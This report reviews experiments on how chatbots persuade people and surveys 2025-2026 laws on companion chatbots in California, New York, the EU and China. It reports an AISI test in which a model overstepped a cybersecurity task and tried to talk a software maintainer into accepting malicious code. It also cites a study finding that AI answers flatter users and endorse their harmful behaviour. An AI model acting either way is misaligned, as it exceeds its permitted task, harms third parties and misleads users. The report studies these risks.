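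In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. Some people thought they were talking to an AI, while the researchers told others on screen that they were talking to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a humanlike conversational style.

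Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. In comments afterwards, 45% of the participants given the expert label clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers still found no effect of the label when they excluded those who had suspected an AI.

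Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung got a different result in experiments published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2026. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) explains that participants discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking to either a chatbot or another participant, but in both cases a language model argued for the opposite of their opinion. When people thought it was an AI, they argued back less and changed their minds more.

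The proposed reason is that people see little point in arguing with something they think can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, participants described an AI's opinions as hard-coded or said that it couldn't hold any. When a person disagrees with us, we often defend our view in the hope of changing theirs, and this reminds us why we hold it. People who don't bother to argue with a chatbot miss that reminder, so they may be easier to persuade.

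A third experiment found the reverse. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a Covid-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew it was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI to do better, partly because they thought people would argue with it less. They found no clear difference in how much people argued back, and people saw the supposed human as more neutral.

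| | Boissin and colleagues | Tomaino and Jung | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A conspiracy theory or other doubtful belief | Everyday opinions | A Covid-19 conspiracy theory |
| The supposed human | An "expert" | Another participant | A journalist, student or trainee |
| More persuasive label | Neither | AI | Human |

Tomaino and Jung found an effect of the label and Boissin and colleagues did not, which may be partly because the two studies compared the AI with different kinds of human. Tomaino and Jung used another participant, an equal with whom people are readier to argue. Boissin and colleagues used an expert. Few people expect to change an expert's mind, so they may argue as little with an expert as with an AI. Consistent with this, people in Boissin's experiment used about as many argumentative connecting words with the AI as with the expert.

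The subject probably matters too. Few facts can settle the best time to exercise, so persuasion depends largely on whether people bother to defend their preference. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims that a chatbot can rebut with detailed evidence, and a good rebuttal may work whether or not people try to object. Boissin's participants also had only two rounds to argue back.

Neither explanation accounts for Ballot's result, since a student is closer to an equal than to an expert. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about their sources when their health is at stake, and that the public had become more suspicious of AI since the earlier experiment. Both are plausible, but the study's design may also have exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those with the human label, and had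 no reason to exclude similar people from the AI group. People who doubt what researchers tell them may also doubt a chatbot. The excluded people had similar starting beliefs to the others, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Chance is a less likely explanation. Boissin's experiment had a margin of error of about 2.4 points for comparisons, so the experiment would probably have detected a gap like the 6 points that Ballot found, but it could have missed a gap of 1 or 2 points. Tomaino's account doesn't give the size of the difference, so it could be small.

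A better experiment would compare an AI with both an expert and an equal, on matters of taste as well as fact, and count people's objections. The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that people trust a machine either more or less than a person when it tries to change their minds. This is consistent with the six-country experiment, in which a more humanlike design did not change trust.

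### Knowing what the chatbot is trying to do

People seldom need a label to recognise a chatbot in ordinary use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which specified its position and required it to persuade with facts while hiding its aim.

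| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Those who received the instructions learned something they could use, and they reported more counterarguing. This supports part of Tomaino's explanation, because people seem harder to persuade when they have a reason to argue. But participants reported their counterarguing only after giving their final opinion, so it may be a result of resisting rather than the cause.

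*Just the Facts*, by contrast, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect on how much they changed their minds. But that warning was milder, since it revealed only an aim to persuade, whereas the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also revealed an attempt to hide the aim. People may also be warier of a political campaign than of a chatbot in a study about conspiracy theories. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot becomes less persuasive if people think it is politically biased. People's beliefs about a chatbot's motives may therefore matter more than whether they think it is human.

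### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a set subject. In everyday use, a chatbot could push an opinion only when the subject came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under these conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

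Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. These figures are changes in the share of people on one side of a yes-or-no question about the policy, so they are not comparable with the shifts on a 0 to 100 scale in the other studies. The effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, which would be about 1 point and 11 points on such a scale if answers had a standard deviation of 30 points. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in the British experiments, so it is unlikely that the covert method failed because these people were unusually stubborn.

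The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Their study is the best evidence so far, because it covers weeks of actual use and includes an open conversation for comparison. But the small effect reflects both how often people brought up the policy and how persuasive the chatbot was when they did. Someone who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly have encountered the argument. The effect could be quite different for a subject that people raise every day.

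Timing also favoured the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Although 1 point is small, the true figure could be larger, because with about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison of final opinions would have a margin of error of around 0.09 standard deviations, or nearly 3 points on the scale.

### From the laboratory to an election

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that persuasion is harder outside an experiment, because someone first has to get people's attention and those who already have a view are less easily persuaded.

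*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Simon cites the paper's estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. The saving is only a quarter to about half because, although each chatbot conversation costs very little, the campaign still has to pay to reach voters.

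Campaigns had a chance to try the technology in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that it had worked and found hardly any. In one campaign that sent text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if every one of them had moved by 13 points, as in the contest with debaters, the average shift among everyone targeted would be only about 0.2 points.

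Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. But advertisements, unlike chatbots, can't answer a voter's objections, and many other things can make polls wrong. The texting campaigns did use chatbots, but they used them to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

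People may not act differently even after a chatbot changes their minds. A related experiment with American, Canadian and Polish voters found that chatbots could shift support for candidates. But an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment, and that nobody had measured how they voted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that these don't necessarily accompany effects on attitudes. Conversations packed with information, the best kind for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act politically.

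The most obvious reply to Simon is that small effects can decide elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the voter experiment and the 2025 study, says that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, but that such shifts can matter a great deal in close races. By that standard, even the 1-point change from eight weeks of covert argument is not negligible. But that change was in opinion about one policy, and people rarely choose a candidate on one policy alone.

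Another reply is that AI companies already have the attention that campaigns struggle to buy. Some people ask their chatbot about politics, so a company that wanted to influence them wouldn't have to send text messages. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something close to this case, and their result favours Simon's view. But their chatbot waited for its subject to come up. A company could also change how its chatbot answers people who ask directly about a party or candidate, who are already paying attention and may want to be persuaded.

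Influence does not always require a large audience. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to recruit. AISI acknowledges that these cases don't show how effective the persuasion was. The paper also describes an incident in AISI's own testing in summer 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Influence of this kind would not show up in election results or polling averages, because the model needed to convince only one person.

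## Laws that make chatbots say they are machines

People learned almost nothing new from the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and it did not make the chatbot less persuasive. Legislators have still made such notices a standard safeguard. As of December 2026, California, New York, the European Union and China have rules in force on disclosure and user safety. California and New York have also passed stricter laws for children, which take effect in 2027 and control how a chatbot behaves.

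### What is in force in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, Article 47, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. Its definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), is narrower because the system must simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters.

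Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers almost any AI system that interacts directly with people, including ordinary customer-service chatbots.

| Law | Notice to adults | Notice to minors | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Always, plus a reminder and a prompt to take a break at least every three hours | Damages to the injured person, at least $1,000 per violation |
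| New York, Article 47 | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | Same as for adults | $15,000 a day |
| EU, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Same as for adults | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's law sets no fixed ceiling on damages, because a person who can prove a larger loss can recover all of it. SB 243's extra duties to minors apply only when the company knows that a user is under 18. They include taking reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

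Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that SB 243 doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) is simpler, requiring the company to tell every user, by voice or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human.

Both states also require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking by referring the user to a crisis service. Neither law stops a company from trying to make adults dependent on its chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Trade groups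 opposed the bill, and the enacted text has no such rule. The EU bans some manipulative AI under a separate article, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued them. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, the rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* lists work assistants and educational services among the exemptions.

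Chinese providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that minors and elderly users get extra protection. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the rules, published a draft in December 2025 that would have required chatbots to tell users they were talking to an AI, remind them again if they seemed too dependent, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use.

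### Do users forget that it is a machine?

Disclosure laws are based on the idea that a chatbot captures people because they don't know, or have forgotten, that it is a machine. California and the EU exempt chatbots that nobody would mistake for a person, so their notices to adults are only for those who don't know. New York's repeated notices make sense only if people forget that the chatbot is a machine, or if knowing it is not enough to protect them.

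Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, gave the second reason. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), he says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway. He argues that a reminder "interrupts that process" before an emotional attachment forms.

In some settings, it is a real problem that people don't know they are talking to a machine. GPT-4.5 usually passed as human in Jones and Bergen's Turing test when it was given a persona, so someone who gets a text message from a stranger may well need a notice if the sender is a chatbot. The students in Kleinert's experiment also felt less close to a partner they thought was an AI.

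People who install a companion app have usually chosen to talk to an AI. Some of the users Manoli and colleagues studied were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was sentient. California's notice to adults may never appear in an app openly sold as an AI friend, because a reasonable person would not be misled into thinking it was human.

This evidence doesn't refute Bores's argument, which doesn't depend on users being unaware that they are talking to a machine. Researchers do not appear to have tested the argument directly, by giving some users of companion chatbots regular reminders for several weeks and others none. The closest evidence comes from a 2015 gambling study, in which Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths examined an online slot machine that showed a pop-up message after 1,000 consecutive plays. Almost all players continued after seeing it. About 0.7% of sessions ended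 when the message was simple, and about 1.4% when it also told players that few people play for so long and that a break often helps.

A compulsory break can even backfire. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues reported in 2016 that students who had to stop a computer blackjack game for eight minutes felt a stronger craving to continue than students who played without a break. Gambling involves money and chance, so a lonely person talking to a companion chatbot may react differently. But these studies give little reason to expect that a line of text a user can dismiss will have much effect.

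Many people will also never see a three-hour reminder. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for two hours each morning and two each evening may get only one notice a day, because neither conversation reaches three hours. The woman who spent 15 hours a day with her ChatGPT companion could have received several, but only if New York's law covered ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't, because the law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

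Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health communication and technology, argued in 2026 that reminders could do harm. Someone who feels isolated may find it painful to hear that their one source of support is not human. They also point out that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person and won't judge them, so a reminder might encourage them to reveal more. They want researchers to find out when a reminder helps and when a chatbot should leave it out.

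This argument rests on what users say about their relationships, and it has the same weakness as Bores's, because nobody has measured how lonely users feel after a compulsory reminder. The grief that followed changes to Replika and GPT-4o doesn't settle the question, because losing a personality you like is quite different from reading a notice. A reminder of something users already know may have little effect, good or bad.

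Less humanlike wording has had more measurable effects. People in the six-country experiment sent the plain chatbot fewer messages but trusted it about as much, and an impersonal tone weakened the bond in the experiments that PsyPost described. For legislators who want to reduce attachment, changing how a chatbot talks therefore looks more promising than adding a notice.

### Rules about how a chatbot behaves

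The new laws for children take that approach. California's is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT helped him explore methods. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October.

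The table compares both with New York's existing notice law.

| What the chatbot does | New York's notice law, all users | California from July 2027, under 18 | New York from January 2027, under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have feelings | Allowed, with notices that it isn't human | Banned | Banned |
| Pleads with a user who is leaving | Allowed | Banned if it discourages a break | Banned as an emotional appeal |
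| Hints that it has one more thing to say | Allowed | May count as discouraging a break | Unclear |
| Flatters the user | Allowed | Banned if excessive | Banned |
| Remembers personal matters from an earlier conversation | Allowed | Off by default | Banned |
| Talks for hours | Allowed, with a notice every three hours | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default | No fixed limit |

California requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour it bans, while New York prohibits the features outright. California also lets parents, but no one else, change its default settings, an option New York does not offer.

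Rules against chatbots pressuring users to stay have better experimental support than rules requiring reminders that the chatbot is a machine. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues on replies to users' goodbyes, every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a friendly farewell did. But the participants were adults in a single short chat, so the experiment can't show how much a ban would reduce the time a child spends chatting over a month.

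The new laws may have a weakness. Legislators wrote most of the bans with emotional manipulation in mind, but the most effective reply, a hint at one more thing, worked mainly through curiosity. A company could argue that a chatbot offering a child one more interesting fact has neither made an emotional appeal nor discouraged the child from taking a break.

Time limits may not reduce children's heavy use of chatbots, though they look stronger than prompts because software can end a session even if the child wants to continue. China limited children's gaming time in 2019, but when David Zendle and colleagues later looked for an effect in more than seven billion hours of play, they found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data did not separate children from adults, so a reduction among children could have been hard to see. Children can also get around a limit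 by borrowing an adult's account or moving to another game, and a child whose companion chatbot stops after an hour could likewise open a different app.

As written, Adam's Law may leave companies with no specific duty to give children in California reminders during the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and most new California laws take effect on 1 January. But its own rules on reminders, time limits and banned behaviour don't start until 1 July 2027. The crisis protocol and the "reasonable person" notice would remain in the meantime.

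The new protections cover adults only when a company can't tell that they are adults. China's rules may also miss some vulnerable people. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, criticise the Chinese rules for using a single criterion and propose taking a user's mental condition into account. Their proposal fits the evidence on companion chatbots better than age alone does, since some of the most distressed users are adults. But it would require companies to judge their users' mental health, which raises a privacy problem.

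### Free expression, lost benefits and enforcement

American companies can object that the state is forcing them to say something. This objection is fairly weak against a short notice, because American courts usually accept compulsory commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. New York's new law is more open to legal challenge because it restricts what a chatbot's words convey, forbidding it to give a minor anything framed as its personal opinion.

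Supporters can reply that these laws regulate product design. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The case later settled, which left the question open. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that a December 2025 presidential order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds.

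Newsom raised the best-known objection about lost benefits in 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) quotes his concern that such broad restrictions could lead to "a total ban" for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely. Adam's Law partly addresses this concern, because children can still use chatbots and parents can relax the limits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

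The objection is stronger against New York's law. Read literally, its ban on using personal information from an earlier session would stop a homework helper from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. It could also stop a chatbot from taking into account that a child had mentioned suicide the day before. California's law avoids this second problem because its limit on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety.

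Industry groups also complain that legislators keep adding rules before anyone has seen how the old ones work. SB 243 had been in force for less than two weeks when the Senate committee heard a proposal to tighten it in January 2026. But waiting lets harm continue if companies profit from the behaviour in question. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Users trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them more, which gives companies little reason to fix the problem voluntarily.

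Flattery is hard to define. The test in a June 2026 draft of Adam's Law was whether agreement was likely to impair a user's autonomy. The final version instead bans praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Auditors can judge this from a transcript more easily than they can judge an effect on someone's autonomy, but they could still disagree about how much praise a child's poem deserved.

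Rules for children also depend on knowing who is a child. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine a user's age or to apply the main child protections to everyone. New York will not let companies accept a user's unsupported claim to be an adult. Adults will therefore have to give up some privacy or accept a more restricted chatbot. To limit the loss of privacy, New York requires companies to delete the age data after the check and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare.

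No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under SB 243, Article 47 or Article 50 by early December 2026. Authorities have mostly relied on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age checks. The claims in two American cases are still unproven. Kentucky has sued a companion chatbot company, Nelson Mullins reports, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

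Official information about compliance will arrive slowly. From July 2027, companies must tell California how often they referred users to a crisis service, but not how many people saw a reminder or stopped talking after one. Adam's Law requires the first independent audits by January 2029 but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.
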